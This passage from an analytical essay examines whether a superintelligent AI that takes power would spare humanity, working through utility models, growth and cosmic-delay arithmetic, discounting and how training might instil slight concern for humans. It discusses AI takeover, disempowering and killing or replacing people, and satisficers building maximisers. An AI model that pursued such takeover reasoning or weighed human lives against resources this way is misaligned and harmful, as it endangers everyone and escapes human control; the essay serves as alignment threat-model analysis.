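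Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. By slight caring he meant caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would call what the commenter described "slight preferences". He agreed that an AI's potential gains could outweigh such preferences, and that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the beings who were using the matter first. In a later comment he described relative and absolute concern in his own words, and said that he was predicting the relative kind, which holds however rich the agent becomes.

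The reply answers the charge of fallacy by defining slight care as willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources. An agent that cares slightly in this sense will give up that much, so the remaining dispute is about premise 2 and how likely an AI is to care in this way.

The allocation model also makes the reply's first claim look too strong. If $W$ is fixed, an agent will give up the same fraction at every level of wealth only if its returns are roughly logarithmic. With linear returns, $W$ has to rise in proportion to $R$ to keep that fraction constant. So relative concern needs diminishing returns after all, a goal in which humans count for more as the agent gets richer, or a rule that doesn't weigh humans against resources. Greenblatt seems to have such a rule in mind when he points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more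 galaxy.

Another comment estimated the absolute amount of computation an agent would give up by keeping a person alive. By a rough estimate, matter could perform at least $10^{35}$ operations per second per kilogram. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs a hundred times that weight in supporting matter, keeping them alive for one second uses matter that could have performed about $10^{39}$ operations, or about as many as all of today's computers would perform in three billion years. The commenter concluded that this rules out biological humans altogether. But the same assumption increases the agent's total computation by the same factor, and we can't draw a conclusion from the estimate without knowing how much the agent values an operation compared with a human life.

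### Which kind of concern would training produce?

The reply to Greenblatt was that relative concern describes some common human behaviour, and also "parliaments of subagents" (minds made of several drives that bargain with one another), but fits "generic RL agents" poorly. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training process that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

Bargaining tends to produce fixed shares. In the standard theory, developed by the mathematician John Nash, the parties settle on the split that maximises the product of their gains, with each gain raised to the power of that party's bargaining strength. If a drive with a billionth of the strength wants resources for humans and the rest want paperclips, this product is the Cobb–Douglas function again, and humans get a billionth of the resources. But the drives might not keep bargaining. A different commenter gave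 about a 50 per cent chance that AIs able to reason about their own goals would end up maximising whichever motivation was strongest, because pressure on a mind to become stable might leave one motivation in full control.

Another critic objected more bluntly that Greenblatt seemed to be building human scope insensitivity into a superintelligence. Scope insensitivity is people's tendency to value, for example, saving 2,000 birds almost as much as saving 200,000. The critic thought an advanced mind was very unlikely to share this tendency, because a general version of it would badly damage the mind's other abilities. Greenblatt answered that an advanced AI's preferences might well be nonlinear, or might concern more than the final arrangement of matter, and could still be very inhuman in other ways.

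I think the challenge conflates how an agent values resources with how capable it is. An agent with logarithmic returns can count galaxies as accurately as one with linear returns, and it always prefers more of them. It differs in which gambles it will take and how it trades one goal against another, but these differences don't make it worse at physics or engineering.

The claim about RL agents has a similar gap. Reinforcement learning does push a system towards a higher expected score, which is linear in the score but not necessarily in resources. A program that passes all its tests gets full marks, and a galaxy of extra computers would not raise its score. No training run has ever offered a system a galaxy, so training leaves open how much the system would value each additional one. Yudkowsky makes a related point about people with little ambition. Nobody has ever offered them the universe,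 so their behaviour tells us little about whether they would want it. The behaviour of an AI that looks easily satisfied or kind likewise tells us little about what it would want if it could have the universe.

### Competing claims, and how many humans to keep

Even relative concern can fail if an agent has it for too many things. One reader suggested that an AI might sincerely try to give humans a small fraction, but have an almost endless list of other things with an equal claim. Under a Cobb–Douglas goal with a trillion equal causes, each would get a trillionth. That is plenty to feed everyone, but far less than the billionth that Greenblatt roughly estimates the agent would lose to delay if it left Earth undestroyed. The delay would also affect all the other causes. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if Bernard Arnault spent 77 dollars on each of a series of random things, he would run out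 of money before he reached three billion, and there are many more possible things than that. This is a good reason not to expect any particular odd purchase. The argument is weaker for an AI trained on human writing, if that training makes it more likely to care about humans than about a random item.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* described the difficulty as the difference between "caring a little" and "caring enough". How much caring is enough depends partly on how many humans the agent wants. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, argues that an AI is unlikely to kill billions through its industrial growth and let the rest live. That would take a "Goldilocks-level" preference, strong enough for the AI to disarm humanity without killing everyone, even though this would probably take more effort, yet too weak for it to care about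 billions of deaths along the way.

This is persuasive if the agent values each human life separately. If saving each person takes about the same resources and each person is worth the same, the agent saves everyone or no one, which is another corner solution. But an agent might value the existence of humanity and care little about the number of people, as a zoo wants some pandas but doesn't need them all. The first ten thousand humans would then be worth nearly all of $W$, and the agent would keep a small population for a wide range of $W$.

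### Does a weak preference survive many choices?

The commenter with the peaches raised a further difficulty. Imagine a model that replaces galaxies with things, one of which is a preserved Earth, and that doesn't always pick its favourite. It picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of how much it values that option, a pattern known as Boltzmann rationality. If preserving Earth is worth $w_E$ to it and the best alternative is worth $w_A$, then

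$$P(\text{Earth})=\frac{e^{w_E}}{e^{w_E}+e^{w_A}}.$$

When Earth is worth 2 less than the alternative, the model still picks it about 12 per cent of the time. Suppose that preserving Earth takes ten steps, and that picking the alternative at any step is irreversible. If the model chooses independently each time, the chance that it picks Earth at all ten steps is $0.12^{10}$, or less than one in a billion. So an AI might choose to save humans when someone asks it a quick question, but almost never do so when it has to carry out a long plan.

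This is a fair warning about inferring what an AI will do from what it says it would do, but it shows less about maximising agents. The model in the example values Earth less than the alternative and picks it only by mistake, and a long plan gives it more chances to correct the mistake. But a maximising agent for which $W$ exceeds the value it gives up by keeping humans alive compares whole plans, chooses the one that keeps them, and finds the same plan best at every later step unless it learns something new. If it gives up that value in stages, the choice gets easier over time, because it has less left to give up for the same $W$.

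Planning matters most at the start, because the agent has to decide what to do with Earth while it still has few resources, perhaps none beyond the Solar System. A logarithmic agent that considered only its current resources might find that humans were using half of them. For the agent in the table, that half is worth about 693, so it would refuse to give it up. If it also considered the billion galaxies it could later acquire, it would find the loss tiny and let humans keep what they were using.

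A real agent with a sound preference might still make errors, and it can't undo killing humans, whereas if it spares them it can still kill them later. If it faced the choice once a day and chose wrongly one time in a million, humans would have an even chance of lasting about 1,900 years. The agent could avoid most of this risk by committing itself, for instance by building a habitat that runs without further decisions or by putting a separate system in charge of the habitat. It would have good reason to do so, because the commitment takes few resources and protects something it wants, a reason that an agent sparing humans only by mistake would lack.

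Greenblatt raises a more ordinary version of the worry in the Redwood Research notes. People and organisations are bad at getting round to very low-priority tasks, even ones that need very few resources, because each takes some attention and organising. He thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would slightly want humans alive, know that it did, and never act on it. An agent in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might handle small matters better than people do. Levin is less willing to assume that the agent would measure its losses in galaxies at all. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious persona, and he expects some of this to last. If he is right, the preservation condition describes only some of the agents worth worrying about.

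### Rules, and agents content with enough

An agent could also treat human survival as a side constraint, a rule it never weighs against its goal. It would then maximise $V(x)$ only over plans that keep humans alive. With this constraint, the linear agent that refused to give up one galaxy would give up a million if human survival required it. It needs no $W$, and the size of its resources doesn't matter.

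The rule is hard to word. Every plan carries some risk of killing everyone, so the rule has to allow some risk, because an absolute ban would rule out every plan. If it permits a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a maximiser will run that full risk to gain a single extra star. A rule against killing people may also fail to forbid letting them freeze. The agent will also look for whatever takes the fewest resources to provide and still counts as a living human. One reader of Greenblatt's post compared this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy, and thought that a fake would satisfy many real desires. The commenter with the peaches suspected that small motivations might lead an AI to optimise Earth for economic growth or beauty and kill everyone in the process. Greenblatt took this possibility seriously, but noted that an agent could do such things to Earth and still use a small amount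 of resources to keep humans alive.

Another hope is an agent that doesn't maximise, such as a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected value reaches some threshold. A satisficer that wanted a million paperclips could stop when it had them and leave the Sun alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that this arrangement isn't stable, because building a paperclip maximiser would also get the satisficer its million paperclips, so it has no objection to building one. For a lazy agent, that might even be the easiest course, since the maximiser would do the work.

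This shows that a satisficer may build a maximiser, but concluding that it will requires a further assumption. Running one small factory would also meet the threshold, so the outcome depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable plans. Concern for humans can also change the outcome. If the satisficer also requires a 99 per cent chance that humans survive, building an indifferent maximiser is no longer acceptable. It could still build a maximiser that keeps humans alive, but their survival would then depend on how well it had specified that goal.

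Yudkowsky also has a simpler, independent argument. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He compares such systems with the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn as part of being good at winning. Building a version that gave pawns away once victory was certain would take extra work. Developers might choose to do that work, and Yudkowsky allows that an international treaty could stop the AI race. Without a treaty, a contented agent protects humans only if it also keeps less contented agents from taking the Sun's energy. An agent that wanted only a million paperclips, and had them, would not bother to do that.

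## Does the argument survive when the agent's resources grow?

An agent that had just taken power would have only Earth's mines, power stations and factories, with billions of people living among them. Keeping those people alive might take half of the agent's resources, even if the same amount would be a billionth of its total once it had expanded to other galaxies.

Growth matters to the thin-slice argument for two reasons. The agent's final wealth affects how much it values each galaxy it gives up. The agent also uses its early resources to acquire more, so whatever it leaves to humans at the start can't contribute to its growth.

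### A richer agent and the same slice

Suppose keeping humans alive always takes one galaxy, the agent values their survival at 10, and its total resources $R$ grow. A linear agent that values every galaxy at 1,000 refuses to give one up for them, whether it has ten galaxies or ten billion.

With diminishing returns, having more resources changes the agent's decision. The logarithmic agent, which values its galaxies at $1{,}000\ln x$, would lose about 105 units of value by giving up one galaxy out of ten, but only 1 by giving up one out of a thousand. It starts keeping humans when it has just over 100 galaxies. The square-root agent starts when it has about 2,500.

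An agent with relative concern gives humans more as it gets richer, because their fraction stays the same.

The argument assumes that keeping humans alive takes a fixed amount of resources, however much the agent has. That is true of leaving them a planet or a star, but Greenblatt expects the main loss to come from delay, which affects everything the agent will ever own and so grows with its resources.

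### Seed capital

Let the agent start with $R_0$ and grow at a steady rate $g$, so that after time $t$ it has $R_0e^{gt}$. If it sets aside an amount $s$ for humans at the start, and that part doesn't grow, the total after time $t$ is $(R_0-s)e^{gt}+s$. As a fraction of what there would have been, the shortfall is

$$\frac{R_0e^{gt}-(R_0-s)e^{gt}-s}{R_0e^{gt}}=\frac{s}{R_0}\left(1-e^{-gt}\right),$$

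which tends to $s/R_0$ as time passes. An agent that sets aside half of its first factories ends up with half as much as it could have had, for as long as growth continues. The humans' own holding soon becomes a negligible part of the total, but the agent's loss never does. Someone who spends half their savings at 20 likewise has half the pension at 65, however small the original sum looks by then.

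Now suppose growth stops at a ceiling $K$. The agent gets there either way, only later if it has set something aside. Starting from $R_0$ takes $\ln(K/R_0)/g$, and starting from $R_0-s$ takes $\ln(K/(R_0-s))/g$. The difference is

$$\text{delay}=\frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(\frac{R_0}{R_0-s}\right)=\frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-s/R_0}\right).$$

The delay does not depend on the ceiling, so it is the same whether the agent ends up with one star or a billion galaxies. Setting aside half of its resources at the start always delays the agent by one doubling time. For example, if its resources double every year, $g$ is $\ln 2$ per year and the delay is exactly one year.

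Known physics does limit how far resources can grow. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) collects several calculations of how soon growth would reach that limit. In one, the physicist Tom Murphy assumed that energy use would grow by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500. Reaching every star by then is impossible because the galaxy is 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light.

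An agent that doubled its energy use every year would get there much sooner. Starting from the 12 trillion watts that humanity uses, it would need the Sun's whole output after about 45 years. After that, the speed of its ships would limit its growth. After $t$ years of spreading at a steady speed, it would occupy a sphere whose volume is proportional to $t^3$, and an agent that had left a year later would occupy a volume smaller by a fraction of about $3/t$. That is 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and three parts in a million after a million years. In a universe that wasn't expanding, the fraction would keep falling towards zero.

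### How many galaxies a year of delay loses

Because our universe is expanding, the loss from a year's delay eventually stops falling. Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. The region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year, and a sphere's volume changes three times as fast, proportionally, as its radius. The yearly loss is therefore

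$$\frac{3}{16.5\times10^{9}}\approx1.8\times10^{-10},$$

or one part in 5.5 billion. Multiplied by Ord's unrounded estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies, it comes to about three galaxies a year. On these figures, a delay of one month loses a quarter of a galaxy.

The number of galaxies lost with each year of delay depends on how many the agent could have reached. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses a lower count of 4 billion, which would make the loss about 0.7 of a galaxy a year. An agent whose ships travelled at half the speed of light would lose about 0.4. Ord finds, though, that the fraction lost each year is largely unchanged for speeds between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light, and that it will stay nearly constant for a long time. The agent would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the galaxies it could reach, and a billion years to lose 20 per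 cent.

This table applies the yearly figures to an agent whose resources double every year.

| What the agent sets aside | Delay | Galaxies it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of its starting resources | 5 days | 0.04 |
| Half of its starting resources | 1 year | 3 |
| 90 per cent of its starting resources | 3.3 years | 10 |
| 99.9 per cent of its starting resources | 10 years | 30 |
| Earth's sunlight, once it has all the rest of the Sun's | 0.02 seconds | 0.000000002 |

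The last row differs from the others only in when the agent sets the resources aside. Earth's sunlight is a vast amount of power to an agent with humanity's present industry, but it is worth only a fiftieth of a second of growth to an agent that has surrounded the Sun.

While the agent waits, stars burn fuel and galaxies slip out of reach. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so each year's delay wastes about a five-billionth of its remaining light. Most stars are smaller and last much longer. Ord adds that the wasted starlight would be insignificant to an agent that could release a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter.

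Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives the same yearly figure and argues against a "grand strategy of haste", because the loss should be judged relative to humanity's whole potential. In the later paper, he lists improvements that would justify a year's delay, such as raising the speed of spacecraft or the chance of a successful launch by one part in five billion. A linear agent would wait for any of these, because the gain from each grows with the total it will own. But human survival doesn't become more valuable to a linear agent as its reach grows, so Ord's reasoning gives it no reason to wait for people to get to safety.

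A delay loses the agent the same fraction of its resources however large they are, so wealth also affects the preservation condition differently from before. If the agent's reach doubles, a year's delay loses it twice as many galaxies. Wealth is therefore no longer neutral for the linear agent, which loses twice as much value by sparing humans. The logarithmic agent loses the same value as before, and the square-root agent loses about 1.4 times as much, although its loss is still tiny. If sparing humans delays the agent, a larger universe makes them safer only when returns diminish faster than logarithmically, as they do for an agent that has nearly reached a ceiling on its total value.

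The yearly figure assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density. In the fits to DESI's first-year data that include all the supernovae, Gialamas finds that the density has recently fallen by about 10 per cent. If it kept falling and the expansion eventually reversed, galaxies might stop moving out of reach, but the agent would face a final collapse. Gialamas notes that the 93.8 per cent probability of an eventual reversal doesn't establish when the contraction would begin. Ord also considers the opposite case, where dark energy gets denser and eventually tears atoms apart. An agent that expected either ending might have much less time, and so more reason to hurry.

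### Growing first and sheltering people later

Given the table, an obvious plan for an agent that slightly prefers humans alive is to wait until it has far more resources before giving any up. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes worried about an early choice that seemed much harder to get around, between building collectors at full speed from Earth's material and starting more slowly with the Moon and then Mercury. Greenblatt replied that the agent could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause as needed to move people in before the damaged environment killed them, and then finish the expansion. It could improve the shelters later.

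On this plan, the delay is no longer than the pause, because the agent resumes from the size it had already reached. Greenblatt estimates that getting everyone into shelters would take less than a month, and he thinks it very unlikely to take as long as a year. For growing in space instead of destroying Earth, his outer limit is three years.

The plan works only if early growth doesn't kill people before the shelters are ready. Suppose the agent starts with humanity's 12 trillion watts, uses all its power on Earth and doubles that power every year. After ten years its waste heat would be about a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the average surface temperature would rise by roughly 7°C. After thirteen years the rise would be more than 40°C, not counting extra water vapour and other effects that would add to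 the warming.

An agent growing at this rate therefore has about a decade before it must shelter people or move its industry into space. By then it would have a thousand times humanity's present energy supply, or about 1.5 million watts per person. Setting aside an amount equal to half its original resources would delay its growth by about six hours at that point, compared with a year at the start. The time needed to gather eight billion people would matter far more than the materials for the shelters. Pollution or fighting could leave the agent less than a decade, though, and an agent that grew faster would also have less time to build.

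The commenter objects that even this delay loses a lot of galaxies. Ord's figures put the loss at about a quarter of a galaxy for a month, three for a year and nine for three years. A linear agent that values each galaxy at 1,000 would wait a month only if it valued human survival at more than about 250. If it valued human survival at 10, it would wait at most about 29 hours, so the objection is decisive unless the agent can get everyone to safety in that time.

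An agent with relative concern can wait longer, but how much longer depends on what "slight" means. Giving up a billionth of its resources, the top of Greenblatt's range, allows a delay of about five years, which is enough for any of Greenblatt's plans. A trillionth, the bottom of the range, allows less than two days. That is too short for the month Greenblatt allots for sheltering people, which would take about 17 trillionths.

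Uploads might not save much time either. Greenblatt says the main loss from uploading everyone is also a small delay, for gathering people and scanning them before they die, and thinks the two delays are comparable. An estimate of a trillionth for uploads therefore implies that the agent could gather and scan everyone with less than two days' loss of growth. It might manage this if it could scan people where they lived while its factories kept running. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a plan with almost no delay. The agent would skip even the scanning and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, but everyone now alive would die.

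### Astronomical waste

On a much older argument, even a second of delay is an enormous loss. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many worthwhile lives fail to exist while settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is delayed. He assumes $10^{13}$ stars, each able to power $10^{42}$ operations per second, and $10^{17}$ operations per second for a human mind. The supercluster could then run $10^{38}$ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses $10^{38}$ lives, or about $10^{29}$ a second. Without digital minds, and with ten billion biological people around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

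*The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* uses an argument of this kind against the people alive today. It equates a delay of 0.1 attoseconds, about the time light takes to cross a quarter of a hydrogen atom, with the deaths of all 7.9 billion people then living. Bostrom's digital figure of $10^{29}$ lives a second gives about the same result, ten billion lives in 0.1 attoseconds. The post concludes that a superintelligence could justifiably ignore the needs of present forms of value and use every accessible resource to settle space, unless we value those forms on the same scale.

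Bostrom concluded instead that a civilisation trying to create as many good lives as possible also has to consider the chance that it never spreads at all. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that cutting this risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. With Ord's later figures, the acceptable delay is about 50 million years.

For a maximising agent with linear returns, this makes safety far more important than speed, whatever it wants to fill the galaxies with. It should accept a year's delay to reduce its chance of total failure by one in five billion. An agent that hurried to dismantle Earth could easily run a larger risk, perhaps by relying on machines it hadn't finished testing. A careful agent might therefore take some of the time that Greenblatt attributes to sparing humans anyway, and it could move people into shelters in the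 meantime.

The same trade can count against sparing humans. If sparing them left a one-in-a-million chance that they would one day take everything from the agent, that risk would be as bad for the agent as a delay of 5,000 years. An agent that thought the risk was that high would care much more about guarding people than about the month it took to shelter them.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on what the agent values. He assumes linear returns to the number of people, meaning that a life counts for no less when many others exist. He allows some departure from this, as long as at least one significant part of what is good still adds up roughly linearly. Yudkowsky's messy goal could make delay a large loss in the same way.

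### An impatient agent

So far the agent has cared equally about a paperclip made today and one made in ten billion years. Suppose instead that it discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, so that a paperclip next year is worth as much to it as $1/1.05$ of a paperclip now. A month's delay then reduces the value of all its future plans by

$$1-1.05^{-1/12}\approx0.4\text{ per cent}.$$

This is more than 200 million times the fraction that a patient agent loses when galaxies move out of reach. An agent willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to humans would not give up that much.

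A much lower discount rate could have the same effect. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that slight concern for humans might not keep them alive if a month's delay lost the agent much more than one part in a million of value. That is a discount rate of about 0.0012 per cent a year, at which something 58,000 years away is worth half as much as it would be now. Greenblatt adds that several kinds of preference could produce high discount rates without ordinary impatience. For example, an agent that thought it had a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed each year would discount at about that rate until it felt safer.

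But discounting also reduces how much the agent has to lose. At 5 per cent a year, a star that takes 1,000 years to reach is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a star today, so other galaxies are worth practically nothing. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. At that density, if the agent spread at close to the speed of light, all the stars it ever reached would together be worth less than a thousand stars today.

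This can save people if the agent's concern is absolute. The agent in the earlier example would give up as many as eight million stars, worth 1,000 points each, to avoid killing eight billion people. If it is patient, it can pause only very briefly for their sake. Ord's estimate of $10^{21}$ to $10^{23}$ stars within reach implies that between 6,000 and 600,000 of them become unreachable every second, so the agent would lose eight million stars in between 13 seconds and 21 minutes.

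If the same agent discounts at 5 per cent, its whole future in space is worth less than a million points today. It would immediately lose eight billion points by killing everyone, so it would rather never leave Earth than kill them. Impatience therefore makes an agent more dangerous if it offers humans a small fraction of its resources, but less dangerous if it minds killing people now.

The answer changes again if the agent values each century of human existence separately, because it then discounts future humans as heavily as future stars. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* worried that a superintelligence with any discount rate above zero might care more about quickly finishing its immediate goals, for instance by turning the biosphere into computers, than about humanity's long-term survival, which it would value only slightly.

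### When the agent doesn't know how rich it will be

At the start, the agent won't know whether its ships can reach other galaxies or whether another civilisation already owns those galaxies. For a logarithmic agent, the outcomes in which it has few resources matter most. Suppose that if it can never leave the Solar System, humans will end up using half of the available resources, which the agent counts as a loss of 693. If it valued human survival at 10 and had to decide immediately, a 1 per cent chance of being stuck would give it an expected loss of about 7, so it would keep humans. It would not keep them if the chance were 2 per cent, because the expected loss would then be about 14. The loss in outcomes where it owns a billion galaxies would be too small to change either decision.

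However, the agent rarely has to decide immediately. It can keep people alive while it tests its ships, then decide. Waiting slows its growth most at the start, when humans take up the largest share of the resources it could use to expand.

A linear agent gives most weight to the richest outcomes. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that growth has no ceiling. After enough doublings, nearly all of its expected resources come from that case, where setting aside half its early resources means losing half of everything. The agent would then act almost as if it were sure that growth is unlimited, and the result that it loses only a year would hardly matter. Vinding thinks the limits of known physics are very likely to hold, but can't rule out unknown sources of energy or the creation of new universes. If the unlimited case is truly infinite, both plans have infinite expected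 value, and the agent can't choose between them by comparing expected values.

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, describes a bargain that such uncertainty might make possible. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* recalls Dai's earlier suggestion that the potential waste in our universe might be too small to care about. Someone unsure about morality might give some weight to total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being. The utilitarian part of that person would gladly have given up influence in a universe like ours for more influence in a far richer one. Dai suggests that it might therefore be rational to act as if the utilitarian part had made this deal with the person's other parts.

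The bargain could favour humans when applied to an agent with two drives. Suppose one is to make as many paperclips as possible and the other is to secure just one galaxy for humans. The drives have equal power, and the universe is equally likely to contain one galaxy or a thousand. An equal split would give humans only half a galaxy in the small universe, but 499 more than the human drive requires in the large one. Both drives are better satisfied on average if humans get the only galaxy in the small universe and one galaxy in the large one, leaving 999 for paperclips.

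An agent in the small universe would have to honour a deal it never made, after learning that paperclips lose out under that deal. Dai accepts that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. The bargain also needs two drives, each with its own share of power, so it cannot occur within a single maximiser that adds the value of humans to the value of paperclips.

### If the humans multiply

The amount of resources humans need may not stay the same either. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year grows by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, in a thousand years. Eight billion people would become roughly 170 trillion. At 100 watts each, their bodies would use about a tenth as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. They would use as much as Earth receives after about 1,200 years, and as much as the Sun's entire output after about 3,400.

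Starting with fewer people only postpones this. A shelter of ten thousand people would reach eight billion in less than 1,400 years at the same rate.

The human population might not keep growing this quickly. It now grows by slightly less than 1 per cent a year, and most demographers expect it to peak this century. Over a thousand years, though, groups that want large families could come to make up most of the population, and if people stopped ageing, the population would grow even with few births.

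If the agent gives humans a fixed amount of resources, population growth won't increase that amount, but it will leave less for each person. Earth now receives about 21 million watts of sunlight per person. After a thousand years of 1 per cent annual population growth, this would fall to about 1,000 watts. Crops typically turn no more than about 1 per cent of sunlight into food, so even farming the whole planet, including the oceans, would provide only a tenth of the energy people's bodies need. Long before then, the population would have to stop growing, find a much better way of making food or be given more room.

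An agent with relative concern would give the humans more room, but never enough for their population to keep growing at 1 per cent a year. A billionth of all the starlight within reach is about as much as the whole Milky Way emits. At that growth rate, people using 100 watts each would need all of it within about 6,000 years. By then, ships from Earth could have crossed only a small part of the galaxy.

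The agent's response to population growth depends on what it cares about. An agent that only wants humanity to exist could cap the population indefinitely. One that mainly objects to killing people would use the fewest resources by preventing births, since each birth adds another person it won't kill. An agent that values each additional life more than the resources it takes would welcome the growth, and might create more people itself.

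The agent would face the decision much sooner with uploads, because copying a mind takes only hardware and power. At Arbital's figure of about 4 watts per upload, eight billion of them would use 32 gigawatts. If their number doubled every year, they would need all of the Sun's output in about 53 years. An agent that chose uploads because they needed the smallest share of its resources would have to control how often they copied themselves.

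## Would the agent have even a slight concern for humans?

Premise 2 of the thin-slice argument is that $W$, the value that human survival has for the agent, is above zero. The most direct way for this to be true is for the agent to have intrinsic concern for humans, which means caring about them for their own sake and not for anything they can provide.

### How an AI might come to care a little

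In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that the way preferences form seems messy, which is part of what makes AI hard to align, and that most minds probably lack simple and coherent preferences. He thought humans would be a natural subject for an AI's incidental preferences, because they created it, interacted with it and looked like important actors in the world. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about humans even slightly.

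Experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) provide some evidence of this untidiness. Twenty models from ten providers chose between pairs of tasks and then had to carry out the ones they chose. The models had similar preferences, many of which training objectives don't easily explain. These were preferences between tasks, though, which are very different from concern for people.

Christiano also cites as evidence the many odd causes that receive more than a trillionth of humanity's income. For example, people protect the environment, avoid killing strangers they mostly don't care about, and treat fictional characters well. But a trillionth is so little money that one enthusiast can pay for a cause everyone else ignores. His evidence shows that among eight billion different minds, somebody cares about almost anything. A single agent, or a million copies of it, has far fewer chances to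 care about any particular thing.

An AI trained on the writing of many people might pick up many of their concerns. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives this training as one possible source of the leftover sympathy for humans that its argument relies on. If the AIs could also stop their successors' values from drifting, the sympathy would last indefinitely. Even a critic of Greenblatt's notes expected most AIs built on Earth to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so central to the training data. But the critic doubted that these AIs would choose the humans over an extra solar system full of computers.

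An AI can also learn what people value without valuing it. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A good salesman can also predict what customers will choose, and may use that skill for their benefit or only for his own.

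Greenblatt puts more weight on a different kind of concern, respect for the wishes of intelligent beings that already exist. An agent can have this respect without any desire to create such beings, just as someone might wish that a village had never been built on a beautiful hillside and still refuse to bulldoze it with people inside. The agent would decide whether to leave humans alone without asking whether they are the best thing to make out of their atoms.

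Greenblatt thinks an AI is reasonably likely to end up with a little of this respect even if its developers make no serious effort at alignment beyond what is commercially useful. He points out that humans have some of it, although it is a very specific thing for a mind to want. A critic replied that this generalises from a single example, and that minds formed in other circumstances will have other desires. But AIs learn from human writing, so the human example is some evidence about them, though they might learn to describe respect without feeling bound by it.

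### Why a little might be almost as hard as a lot

Soares thinks that giving an AI even a slight concern for humans would be nearly as difficult as solving alignment completely, if the concern has to last "under reflection" and at the highest levels of capability. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he refers readers to two ideas rather than arguing for this at length. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, so an AI wouldn't become kinder just by becoming more intelligent. The fragility of value is the idea that human values have many parts, and that a future shaped by a goal missing even one of them could be worthless to us.

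On this view, the hard part is giving the AI the right thing to care about. To give humans even a trillionth of its concern, the agent needs a concept of human survival that still refers to living people when the agent can rebuild anything it likes. If developers could reliably give the agent that concept, they might only have to increase its weight in the agent's goals. One of Greenblatt's critics argued similarly that if there were a decent chance of an AI respecting existing beings, the alignment problem would be 90 per cent solved.

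Soares's claim is persuasive about producing concern on purpose, but it bears less on whether concern could arise by accident. Training may produce a trait that developers have no idea how to give an AI deliberately. Increasing the weight of that concern could also be difficult, because training might reward many other motives more. The orthogonality thesis describes only which minds are possible. As a reader of Greenblatt's notes observed, treating all possible minds as equally likely is an extra assumption, and an unrealistic one for minds that people build for particular purposes.

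It is harder to predict whether a slight concern for humans would survive reflection. An agent that examined its own motives might discard the concern, as people sometimes give up a superstition. It might equally extend it, as some people who began by loving their dog came to care about pigs. Nobody has watched a mind far more capable than ours reconsider its values, so there is little evidence either way.

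### Altered and substitute humans

An agent might care about something humans have, rather than about humans themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on their book's website, that this wouldn't protect us. They mention Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneering AI researcher who thought that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because humans are good at simplifying things, and the company xAI, which hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity will keep people around as sources of both.

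One example is an AI that likes symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, but the AI could use their atoms to make many things that are more symmetrical. Even if it had an unusual idea of symmetry that only humans satisfy, the people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person or engineer improvements. It would also keep these humans using as few resources as possible, probably in something like a farm. Farmers have treated chickens in much the same way, breeding some to lay eggs faster and others for meat, with breasts so large that some cannot walk.

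A stronger preference for a human trait such as curiosity may not protect humans. Suppose the agent values each person's curiosity at 10, and could use the same food and space to support a designed being whose curiosity it values at 11. It would replace everyone. If it cared ten times as much about curiosity, the values would be 100 and 110, and it would still replace everyone.

If the agent also respects existing beings, it might lose 2 whenever it kills somebody. People are then safe if it has the weaker liking for curiosity, because each replacement gains only 1, but not if it has the stronger liking, because each replacement gains 10. An agent that values human traits more can therefore be more dangerous to humans, unless its concern for the actual people also increases.

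Soares expects a weak concern for humans to go wrong in this way, and calls the altered result a "facsimile" of humanity. A reader of his post added that "something about humans" might correlate with healthy, living people while an AI is fairly weak, but stop doing so once the AI is very powerful. A weak AI keeps real humans because it can't make anything it would like better.

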